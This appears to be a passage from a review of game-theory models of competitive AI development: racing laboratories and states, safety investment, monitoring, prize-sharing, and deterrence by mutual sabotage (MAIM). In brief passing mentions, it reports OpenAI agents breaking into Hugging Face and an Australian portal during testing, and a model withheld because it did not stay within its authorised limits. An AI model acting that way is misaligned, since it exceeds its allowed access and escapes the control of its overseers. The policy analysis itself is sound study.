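When teams have private information, adding more of them can lower the risk instead of raising it. At enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% when μ = 2, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ = 5. At μ = 5, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think that merging teams is usually the safer policy, since splitting them up would help only if they could forget what they knew about each other.

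*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models AI laboratories choosing how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. If an extra laboratory leaves the industry's total danger at a given pace unchanged, all the others race harder. If each extra laboratory adds its own danger, laboratories may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

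Gan also estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. This result depends heavily on two assumptions, the 18 months and a 75% disaster risk at that speed, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For races shorter than about 13 months, Gan's model can't reproduce the assumed behaviour.

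### Laggards that gamble

In the 2013 model, the leader always wins when information is public, so the laggard can never cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that can each deploy a dangerous technology early or wait until they understand it better. How much risk they take depends on their relative technical knowledge, how much safety they must give up for better performance, and their enmity toward each other.

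Each of the two states starts with some knowledge and has a fixed chance of learning more in every period. It can then deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the chance of a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge the technology is completely safe, which gives both states a reason to wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster.

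A laggard usually waits if it has little chance of winning or doesn't mind losing much. It is dangerous when it is hostile and capable enough to have a real chance. In one example, such a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys its best AI system. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful system with only a 1% chance of disaster. A close race is then safer than an uneven one. The leader may also take more risk, because winning quickly would stop the laggard from causing a disaster.

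With less enmity or a weaker laggard, the result reverses. The laggard stays out of the race until it catches up, and then both states start taking risks. Stafford and colleagues got similar results when they added more states and when a disaster hurt only the state that caused it.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned players more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so. When both had just chosen the safe option, those who were behind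 were also more likely to switch to the unsafe one.

The evidence about falling behind is weak. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the test in advance. The tests they had planned did not support their predictions. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, unlike a disaster that crosses borders.

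### When safety research backfires

People with better brakes may drive faster, which cancels some of the benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can more than cancel the benefit.

In the example with enmity at 0.3, suppose one state is ahead and deploying the most powerful version available carries a 25% chance of disaster. Both states wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy a weaker version that carries a 5% chance of disaster. The model's rules give an overall disaster risk of about 4%. If researchers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 25% to 15%, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 16%. Reducing the danger further, to 6%, brings the overall risk to about 6%, which is still higher than the original 4%.

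Safety research is more likely to help when states are very hostile to each other, because they may already be deploying their most powerful systems. The case for sharing it is therefore stronger between bitter rivals than between mild ones, though bitter rivals are also less likely to share it.

The 2013 model gives a more favourable answer. If a discovery halves the amount that each precaution slows a team down, a lead of 0.2 protects the leader as well as a lead of 0.4 did before. At enmity 1, the disaster risk falls from 80% to 60%. Teams in that model can't wait, so a safety advance can't tempt them to deploy something they were holding back. The main question for AI is therefore whether developers are holding anything back because of its dangers. They sometimes are. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of a model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.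 A modest improvement in safety could lead to the release of such a model, and whether that raised the overall risk would depend on the size of the improvement.

Stafford and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the problem. Researchers could wait to share their work until it makes a powerful system much safer, or they could focus on making a weaker system safe enough to replace the powerful one.

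### Sharing research, publishing capabilities and widening a lead

| Policy | When it lowers risk | When it raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing safety research** | States would deploy their most powerful systems anyway, or the advance is large | A small advance persuades states to deploy what they were holding back |
| **Publishing how capable a system is** | Luck matters a lot, or the rivals are far apart | The rivals are close and a small lead decides the race |
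| **Publishing how to build a system** | Everyone does it at once, so nobody can get ahead | It makes a hostile laggard capable enough to gamble |
| **Widening a lead** | The laggard gives up | The laggard is hostile and still has a chance |

Lowering enmity never raises the risk in the 2013 model or the two that followed it. In the 2013 model, with a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the risk from 60% to zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity also depends on how much damage losing would do, so states could lower it without becoming friends, through a believable promise to share the benefits of AI or not to use it against the loser. It is hard to make such a promise believable.

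Export controls on chips may both widen a lead and raise enmity. If they increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety in the 2013 model would stay at 0.4 and the disaster risk at 60%. In Stafford and colleagues' model, controls could raise the risk if they left China behind but still able to compete, or lower it if they left China too far behind to try. China's developers are close enough that the first possibility deserves some attention, though neither model shows how large a gap would make a state give up.

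Publishing research, unlike announcing how capable a system is, gives rivals the means to catch up. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave some research private, and that foreign rivals can use them too. The strongest American models mostly stay closed, so the two countries are far from meeting Gan's conditions. A single laboratory that slows down achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

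In Gan's calculations, requiring laboratories to spend more on safety also reduces the risk of disaster less than slowing the pace does. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety research instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule would reduce it to about 4%. These numbers depend on the same assumed scenario, in which safety researchers learn a lot simply by having more time.

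The 2013 model probably understates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal did so during testing and internal use, when no one had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's precautions matter, the fewer precautions both states take, since each bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. With no information and enmity at 1, safety halves if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

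All these models also assume that competitors know how safe their systems are. Rendall and colleagues think that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about this. A state that overestimates the safety of its system could cause a disaster without deciding to cut corners, and lowering enmity would do little to prevent that.

A leader might also give a laggard an incentive to hold back. Stafford and Trager (2022) start from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that promise not to build weapons. An AI leader could similarly offer access to useful models that don't help the laggard build more dangerous ones. The deal would have to leave the laggard better off than racing, and the leader would have to be able to tell whether the laggard was racing anyway. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on races that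 continue over time, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to keep to a slower pace.

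## Models of races that unfold over time

A race for advanced AI lasts for years, so each state can react to what the other has already done. Even if a single round of their game is a prisoner's dilemma, two states might hold back from racing because cheating would end their cooperation.

### Threats about the future

In the worked example with C = 2, a state gets 0.5 if both hold back, 0.7 if it races alone and 0.125 if both race. These can serve as the payoffs for one period of a game that repeats indefinitely. Each state promises to hold back as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after a violation, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

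A cheater gains 0.2 in the first period and loses 0.375 in every later one. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much weight the cheater gives the next period compared with the present one. At a weight of 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 next period and 0.81 the period after. All future periods together count nine times as much as the present, so the cheater gains 0.2 and loses about 3.4. The threat deters cheating as long as the weight is at least 0.2 ÷ 0.575, or about 0.35.

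Slow detection weakens the threat. If the other state takes k periods to notice, the cheater collects 0.7 in each of them before the punishment starts. The threat then works only if the weight to the power k is at least 0.348. This allows detection to take up to 10 periods at a weight of 0.9, but only up to 4 at a weight of 0.8.

The threat also works only if there is a later period in which to carry it out, and an AI race could end in victory or catastrophe. If both states know that the race will end in period 10, neither fears punishment in that period, so both race. Nothing they do in period 9 can then change period 10, so they race in period 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date weakens the threat less, but it still lowers the weight that states place on the future. If a state's weight is 0.95 when the game is sure to continue, a 10% chance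 each period that it ends reduces the weight to 0.855. The longest detection time at which the threat still works then falls from 20 periods to 6.

Cheating might end the game, because a state that has won decisively no longer has to fear its rival. Suppose the weight is 0.9 and a permanent victory is worth 1 in every later period. Keeping to the agreement is worth 5 in total. Cheating for one period is worth more if it brings at least a 41% chance of permanent victory. A catastrophe would also leave nobody to punish the cheater, though fear of one gives both states a separate reason to hold back.

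### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, include that fear in a model of two AI companies. It has four main parts:

- Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
- A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.
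- When the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and end both companies' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which disasters arrive, so a hazard of 0.01 a year means roughly a 1% chance in a year.
- A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α (alpha) and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, β (beta).

Pacing means developing exactly as fast as the threshold rises, which carries no risk. Suppose two companies start level with each other, on the threshold, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. If both pace forever, each company's expected future profit is 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) times its current yearly profit, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future profits lose value. If both race forever, the multiple is 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + hazard).

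With a safety speed of 0.5, a discount rate of 0.05 and net profit growth (α − β) of 0.02, pacing together is worth 25. Racing together is worth 33 if there is no hazard, 25 at a hazard of 0.01 and 20 at 0.02. Both companies therefore prefer joint pacing once the hazard is above 0.01.

That comparison doesn't show what either company would do on its own, so Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs for the hazard. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is above (1 − g)α. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. If α is 0.04 and β is 0.02, the cutoffs are 0.01 and 0.02.

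| Hazard a year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.005** | 25 | 28.6 | Only racing |
| **0.015** | 25 | 22.2 | Racing and pacing |
| **0.03** | 25 | 16.7 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff matches the value comparison because a company can get at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff depends on α alone. If α were 0.025 and β 0.005, net growth would still be 0.02, but the upper cutoff would fall to 0.0125. The more each company's progress hurts the other, the wider the range in which both can be stuck in a race that neither wants.

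In that middle range, a company that slows down alone is safe only until its rival catches up and overtakes it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing until its rival draws level and 0.3448 by racing immediately. The difference is small but enough to keep the race going. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that the leader gains from slowing briefly even against a rival that never slows.

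A slowdown that both companies would have accepted early may no longer be acceptable later, because systems above the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause. Companies far past the threshold face a long and risky wait for safety to catch up, and beyond a certain distance they do better to keep racing.

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because companies then give up less growth by waiting for it. Raising the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.004 and 0.008. This is more encouraging than Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a modest safety advance can tempt states to deploy what they were holding back. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development.

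### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals see a company's progress only after a fixed lag, when it deploys its AI system. During the lag, a company can race in secret. Once its rival notices and starts racing too, both develop at top speed, so the rival can't close the first company's lead. With a lag of two years and a safety speed of half the top speed, that lead equals one year of development at top speed.

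Pacing survives any lag above the upper cutoff, no lag below the lower one, and lags up to some maximum in between. With α at 0.04 and β at 0.02, the formula puts that maximum at about 16 years for a hazard of 0.015, but only 2.6 years for a hazard of 0.011. These limits are long because profits, discounting and danger all change slowly in the example. If all three moved ten times as fast, the limits would be about 20 months and 3 months.

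Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities can make a close and decisive race more dangerous. The two results are compatible. In the Emery-Xu model, competitors choose their precautions once, so they can use information to judge how much risk they need to take to win, but not to punish cheating. Openness is more useful when competitors have an agreement to protect.

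*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models companies that maximise profit and lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that cares about its citizens' lives would have more reason to pace, but governments may also care more than companies do about being ahead. If β were 0.039 and α 0.04, two states would prefer joint pacing at almost any hazard, yet could remain stuck in a race until the hazard reached 0.02. The model also assumes that everyone knows the safety threshold, but nobody knows it for real AI systems.

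### Stopping first or waiting for proof

An earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that companies can never restart once they stop. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both companies have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they stop at or before the point where the extra risk outweighs the extra profit, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too.

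When news travels slowly, the company that stops first falls behind and remains in danger until its rival notices that it has stopped. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even though it is certain to end in disaster. Other equilibria, in which both companies stop, still exist.

Faster news can also do harm if each company suspects that the other will never stop. In one numerical example, each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, both companies may agree to stop at the same moment, though they may also race forever. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, a company does well to stop first, since a willing rival will soon follow. Between those delays, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because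 news arrives fast enough that each company prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, but too slowly for either to risk stopping first. States that distrust each other this much might gain nothing from a modest improvement in monitoring.

### Launching at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the end of a race, when two states could each launch AGI and each must decide whether to go first. Launching costs I. With probability π (pi) the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower receives a share S and the leader the rest. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

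- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading becomes better once the prize exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), but the leader expects to gain overall only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". When the prize is in this range, a state launches at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by following.

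If the follower's share is 0.2, the probability of safety 0.8, the cost 1 and the disaster loss 10, the zone covers prizes from 2.08 to 4.69. At a prize of 3, the leader expects to lose 1.08 and the follower 1.52. Doubling the disaster loss to 20 raises the upper limit to 7.81 but leaves the lower one unchanged, because a larger loss lowers the expected payoff from launching without making either state more willing to wait.

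This result depends on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, its rival launches instead, because the race is already under way. Nuclear deterrence is different, in Tan's account, because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war does discourage a first strike.

The size of an AI disaster matters again if the rival might also wait. If both states get zero when neither launches and the prize is 3, a state should wait when it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that its rival will too. With a disaster loss of 20, this threshold falls to 12.5%. Tan's model is therefore a better guide to the final stage of a race that nobody expects to stop than to a period when states can still negotiate. It also compares payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves the value of waiting for safer technology to later research.

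Tan's model is bleaker when each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In a winner-takes-all race, suppose a state puts its own chance of a safe launch at 80% and its rival's at 70%. It then believes that launching first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If the loss from a disaster is 10, that reduction is worth 1, which equals the cost of launching, so the state prefers leading to following however small the prize is. If both states think this way, a greater fear of disaster makes them launch sooner.

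For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Tan suggests two ways to do this, one of which is to require developers to post a large deposit that they forfeit if they launch without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the disaster loss to make the leader as cautious as a planner who counted both states' losses. Tan accepts that this is impossible if the disaster is global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

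States could also agree to share the prize, though the winner might not keep the promise. In the example, raising the follower's share from 0.2 to 0.4 eliminates the zone, because neither state then gains by launching first until the prize reaches 6.25.

In Tan's account, monitoring lets the leader be careful if it shows that a rival is years away. But it may also prompt the state that is behind to launch an unsafe system first, if that state learns that its rival is about to launch. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

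### A fee that pays for safety research

Deposits and prize-sharing need someone to enforce them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model to propose a scheme that AI laboratories would join voluntarily. A matchmaker pairs laboratories that could gain by sharing compute, data or discoveries. Because such deals speed up the race, the matchmaker charges a fee equal to the extra harm each deal is expected to cause, and spends the money on safety research. Economists call this kind of fee a Pigouvian tax.

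The fee is the rate at which the chance of a safe launch improves, times the amount by which the deal shortens the race, times the disaster loss. If another year of research would raise that chance by 3.2 percentage points and a deal brings the launch forward by six months, the deal adds 1.6 percentage points of risk. With a disaster loss of 10, the fee is 0.16.

Once two laboratories have met, they could avoid the fee by dealing with each other directly. Kapelko's answer is another threat about the future, which is to exclude laboratories that do this from later deals. If there is one deal per period, and each laboratory gains 0.15 from it and pays 0.08 as its half of the fee, cheating saves a laboratory 0.08 once but loses it 0.07 in every later period. The threat works if laboratories value a payoff in the next period at more than about 0.53 times the same payoff now.

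Kapelko proves that the fund eventually closes Tan's zone if the follower gets some share of the prize and not too much of the research also improves capabilities, but this may happen too late. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals makes the zone close only about 1.4 times as fast. If too much of the research speeds up AI development, more deals don't help. US export controls would make the proposal especially hard to use between American and Chinese laboratories.

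### Rewards and penalties for safe conduct

In all these models, players work out their best choice. Evolutionary game theory instead models a population whose members follow simple habits and tend to copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (2019) applied this approach to an AI race of many rounds. Unsafe developers skip precautions and so move faster than safe ones. The winner gets a large prize, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster.

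Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, show how the result depends on the chance of disaster when the race is short and the prize large. If unsafe developers are twice as fast, there are three ranges:

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe winner | Better for the group | Habit that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 50%** | Unsafe | Unsafe |
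| **50% to 83%** | Safe | Unsafe |
| **Above 83%** | Safe | Safe |

These percentages are so high because a disaster in the model ruins only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt everyone else, the group would be better off taking precautions even at much lower levels of risk.

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by copying what their partner did in the previous round. Han and colleagues find that this doesn't help in their model of a race, because an unsafe developer can take the big prize before its rival's change of behaviour does it much harm. This is another case in which victory weakens the threat of punishment.

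In an extension of the model, safe developers can penalise unsafe ones, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. The penalty slows both the unsafe developer and the one that imposes it in the next round. If it is severe enough to stop both, and the prize is large enough, safe conduct spreads through the whole 50% to 83% risk range. Where the risk is lower and speed benefits everyone, penalties can hold back useful innovation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, a 2021 follow-up, proposes voluntary commitments to avoid this problem.

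Safe developers can also reward each other by sharing knowledge or staff, though this somewhat slows the developer that shares. In several cases Han and colleagues studied, rewards kept development safe and made it faster, without the over-regulation that penalties can cause.

*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later overview, treats nations as well as companies as players. The approach suits companies better, because many of them compete in many markets and can copy what worked elsewhere. Two states in a single race for superintelligence would have no earlier races to learn from.

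The penalties in Han and colleagues' model also differ from the export controls that states use now. In the model, a safe developer penalises a rival only after unsafe conduct, so the rival can avoid the penalty by taking precautions. US chip controls slow Chinese developers however careful they are, so the controls give them no reason to be safer.

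## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Export controls slow a rival down whatever it does with its AI. A threat can be more selective, because the state making it can promise to act only if the rival crosses a particular line. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers already face such a threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect that any great power would disable a rival's project before the rival could turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and a state that knows this has little reason to try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

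In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it. They recommend making this less dangerous by discussing in advance what would provoke a response, starting with small responses, and letting rivals check what large projects are for. They deny that they are calling for attacks.

### Five conditions

For the threat to prevent a bid for dominance, five things have to be true:

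1. Rivals can see the project.
2. They can tell when it becomes dangerous.
3. They can disable it.
4. The state running the project believes that they would.
5. Any response stays limited and doesn't grow into a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that much of this already holds. The data centres behind frontier AI are too big and hot to put underground easily, and most developers' security is too weak to keep out a determined state. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an "intelligence recursion" as the danger point, when AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. That could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They also think it would be likely to lead to a loss of control over the resulting AI, so even allies of the state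 running it might want it stopped.

If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Delaney makes a similar calculation with three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He thinks it 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is then about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how someone can find every step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion. Delaney also notes that Russia might have more reason than China to attack because it can't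 otherwise compete.

### When a state would strike

Political scientists call an attack preventive if its purpose is to stop a threat that may arise later, and pre-emptive if its purpose is to get in ahead of an attack that seems imminent. Sabotaging an AI project would usually be preventive. A state considering it has to compare the loss it expects from the rival's success with the cost of striking plus the expected cost of escalation. It strikes if

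**p × L > K + e × W**

- p is the chance that the project gives the rival a decisive lead if nobody interferes;
- L is the loss to the state if that happens;
- K is the direct cost of striking;
- e is the chance that the strike leads to war;
- W is the cost of that war.

This version assumes that a strike always works. If it works with probability d, the left-hand side becomes d × p × L.

With illustrative values of 100 for L, 2 for K, 10% for e and 150 for W, the right-hand side is 2 + 15 = 17, so the state strikes if it thinks the rival has more than a 17% chance of success. If a strike has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold doubles to 34%.

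| Term | If the state overestimates it | If the state underestimates it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's chance of success (p)** | It attacks a harmless project | It lets a real bid succeed |
| **Loss if the rival succeeds (L)** | It attacks over a lead it could have lived with | It accepts a lead it can't live with |
| **Chance that a strike works (d)** | It risks war and achieves little | It passes up a strike that would have worked |
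| **Cost of striking and escalation (K + eW)** | It holds back and its threats lose force | It starts a war it would not have chosen |

Even with good intelligence, a state can end up striking mostly harmless projects. Suppose 5 in every 100 large projects are real bids for dominance that would succeed if left alone, and spies classify each project correctly 90% of the time. On average, they raise the alarm over 4.5 of the real bids and 9.5 of the harmless projects, so about 32% of alarms are correct. That is above the 17% threshold, so the state strikes, even though about two out of three of its targets are harmless.

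*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, describes how such errors could arise. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China is pulling ahead in AI. Or it might count chips carefully and miss a better training method. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because DeepSeek had needed much less computing infrastructure than American developers.

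Deterrence can also fail when both governments understand the project perfectly. With the values above, Beijing would strike at p = 30%, because 30 is more than 17. If Washington thinks Beijing puts the chance of escalation at 20%, it will expect Beijing to put the cost of striking at 32 and hold back. Washington therefore carries on, and Beijing strikes. Delaney notes that Washington might make this mistake because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

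### Root's games

In MAIM, states rarely need to carry out their threats. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, begins with a game in which they do. The United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once. Joint cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. These payoffs are illustrative, not Root's, but they have the same structure:

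| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 5 |
| **US sabotages** | US 5, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

Sabotage is the dominant strategy for both countries. This is a problem for MAIM, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does might as well make its bid for dominance.

Root then adds three features one at a time, and each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. The first is "wonder weapons", military breakthroughs that AGI might bring, which increase both the value of being ahead and the fear of being behind. The second is repetition, which often helps cooperation but can hinder it if an advantage grows each round, since the state that falls behind may lose the ability to punish others. The third is the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, which gives each state a reason to move first in case the other does.

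In the last version, dangers to both countries build up over time. They include misuse of AI, its spread to other states or groups, and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

The table shows how large a shared danger might need to be to change the states' choices. Suppose each state that chooses sabotage adds an expected loss of r to both, perhaps because hostile states can't work together to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival then gets 5 − r, so it prefers to cooperate with such a rival once r is above 1. Between 1 and 2 the game is a stag hunt, and above 2 cooperation is the dominant strategy. As in Tan's model, a danger that stayed the same whatever the two states did would not affect their choices.

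### Drawing a red line

*Refining MAIM*, one researcher's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its biggest weakness is its red lines, the limits whose crossing would trigger a response. Developers automate AI research bit by bit, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, but even its developers can't reliably predict how good it will be, and a foreign government has to judge all this from a distance.

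Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. The MIRI essay objects that this is circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with ordinary spying and doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which is long enough to respond. Talks and small early responses could make the line clearer during that time.

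The power grid is only a partial parallel, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas automated research happens inside a data centre and may look from outside like any other computing. The target also has to recognise a small response as sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, but a developer that blames a failed training run on a software fault won't learn that it has crossed a line.

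### Delay and recovery

Deterrence by denial persuades a state that its attempt will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM starts with denial, but the MIRI essay expresses doubt that sabotage can prevent much. A developer can restart from a saved copy of its model, so an attack may only delay it. To deter a state that expects to dominate the world, rivals might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely.

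*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, raises the related difficulty that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals wreck it. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100, failing and giving up are both worth nothing, and rivals can stop 80% of bids. Trying then has an expected value of 20, so the state should try.

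Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as recursion, so that a state can still develop AI in other ways. If that slower development is worth 30 to the state, the state will prefer it to a bid worth 20, and the threat works. If rivals can stop only 60% of bids, a bid is worth 40 and the threat fails. They think sabotage would still be useful in that case, because it would slow the project and make its owner spend money on protection instead of research.

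A state could protect itself against sabotage by spreading its computing over many sites or moving it underground. Delaney answers that AI computing is currently concentrated and that moving it would be slow and expensive, which might give rivals time to catch up. The argument is therefore stronger for the next few years than for the long run. The MIRI essay proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. That line would be easier to monitor and enforce, but it would delay some of AI's benefits and bring the scheme close to a moratorium.

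### Reasons to strike early

A state that is unsure about a project would often prefer to wait and learn more, but it might prefer to strike now if the project is becoming harder to attack. Suppose a state thinks there is a 25% chance a project is a real bid. It will know for certain in a year, and it is sure the bid can't succeed before then. A strike today has an 80% chance of working. With the earlier costs, striking now is worth 0.8 × 25 − 17 = 3.

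Waiting is worth about 16 if a strike will work just as well next year, because the state will attack only if the bid turns out to be real. If a strike next year would have only a 20% chance of working, waiting is worth less than 1, so the state attacks now even though its evidence is probably wrong.

This is a good reason for Hendrycks and Khoja's advice not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But following the advice is risky because, as the AI Frontiers essay points out, the spying that lets a rival monitor progress could also let it steal the technology.

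The same essay describes how fear can reinforce itself. Each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each considers attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would create this pressure in any race to superintelligence, and that their proposals would reduce it. They are right that the fear doesn't depend on their proposals. But they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as self-defence. Wider acceptance would reduce what a state loses by striking, which makes the threat more believable and false alarms more likely. In the example, if the total loss from striking fell from 17 to 10, a state would strike at a 10% chance that its rival would succeed.

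### The comparison with nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| **Timing of the response** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **Cost of waiting** | Low, if enough weapons survive to retaliate | Possibly permanent defeat |
| **What the target loses** | Its cities | Its project, perhaps only for a while |

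Under MAD, a state whose submarines would survive a surprise attack does not have to strike first, because it can still retaliate afterwards. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that a nuclear attack is a clear red line and that devastating retaliation is very likely. A state facing a rival's AI project cannot count on being able to retaliate later, and it has neither a clear red line nor a high likelihood of devastating retaliation to deter its rival.

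Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and MAD work differently. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to prevent a capability rather than punish its use. They also point out that MAD has lasted even though the real world never quite matched its assumptions, and they need MAIM to last only some years, until states can verify each other's conduct. But nuclear states are less likely to panic because they can retaliate later, and MAIM offers no substitute for that ability.

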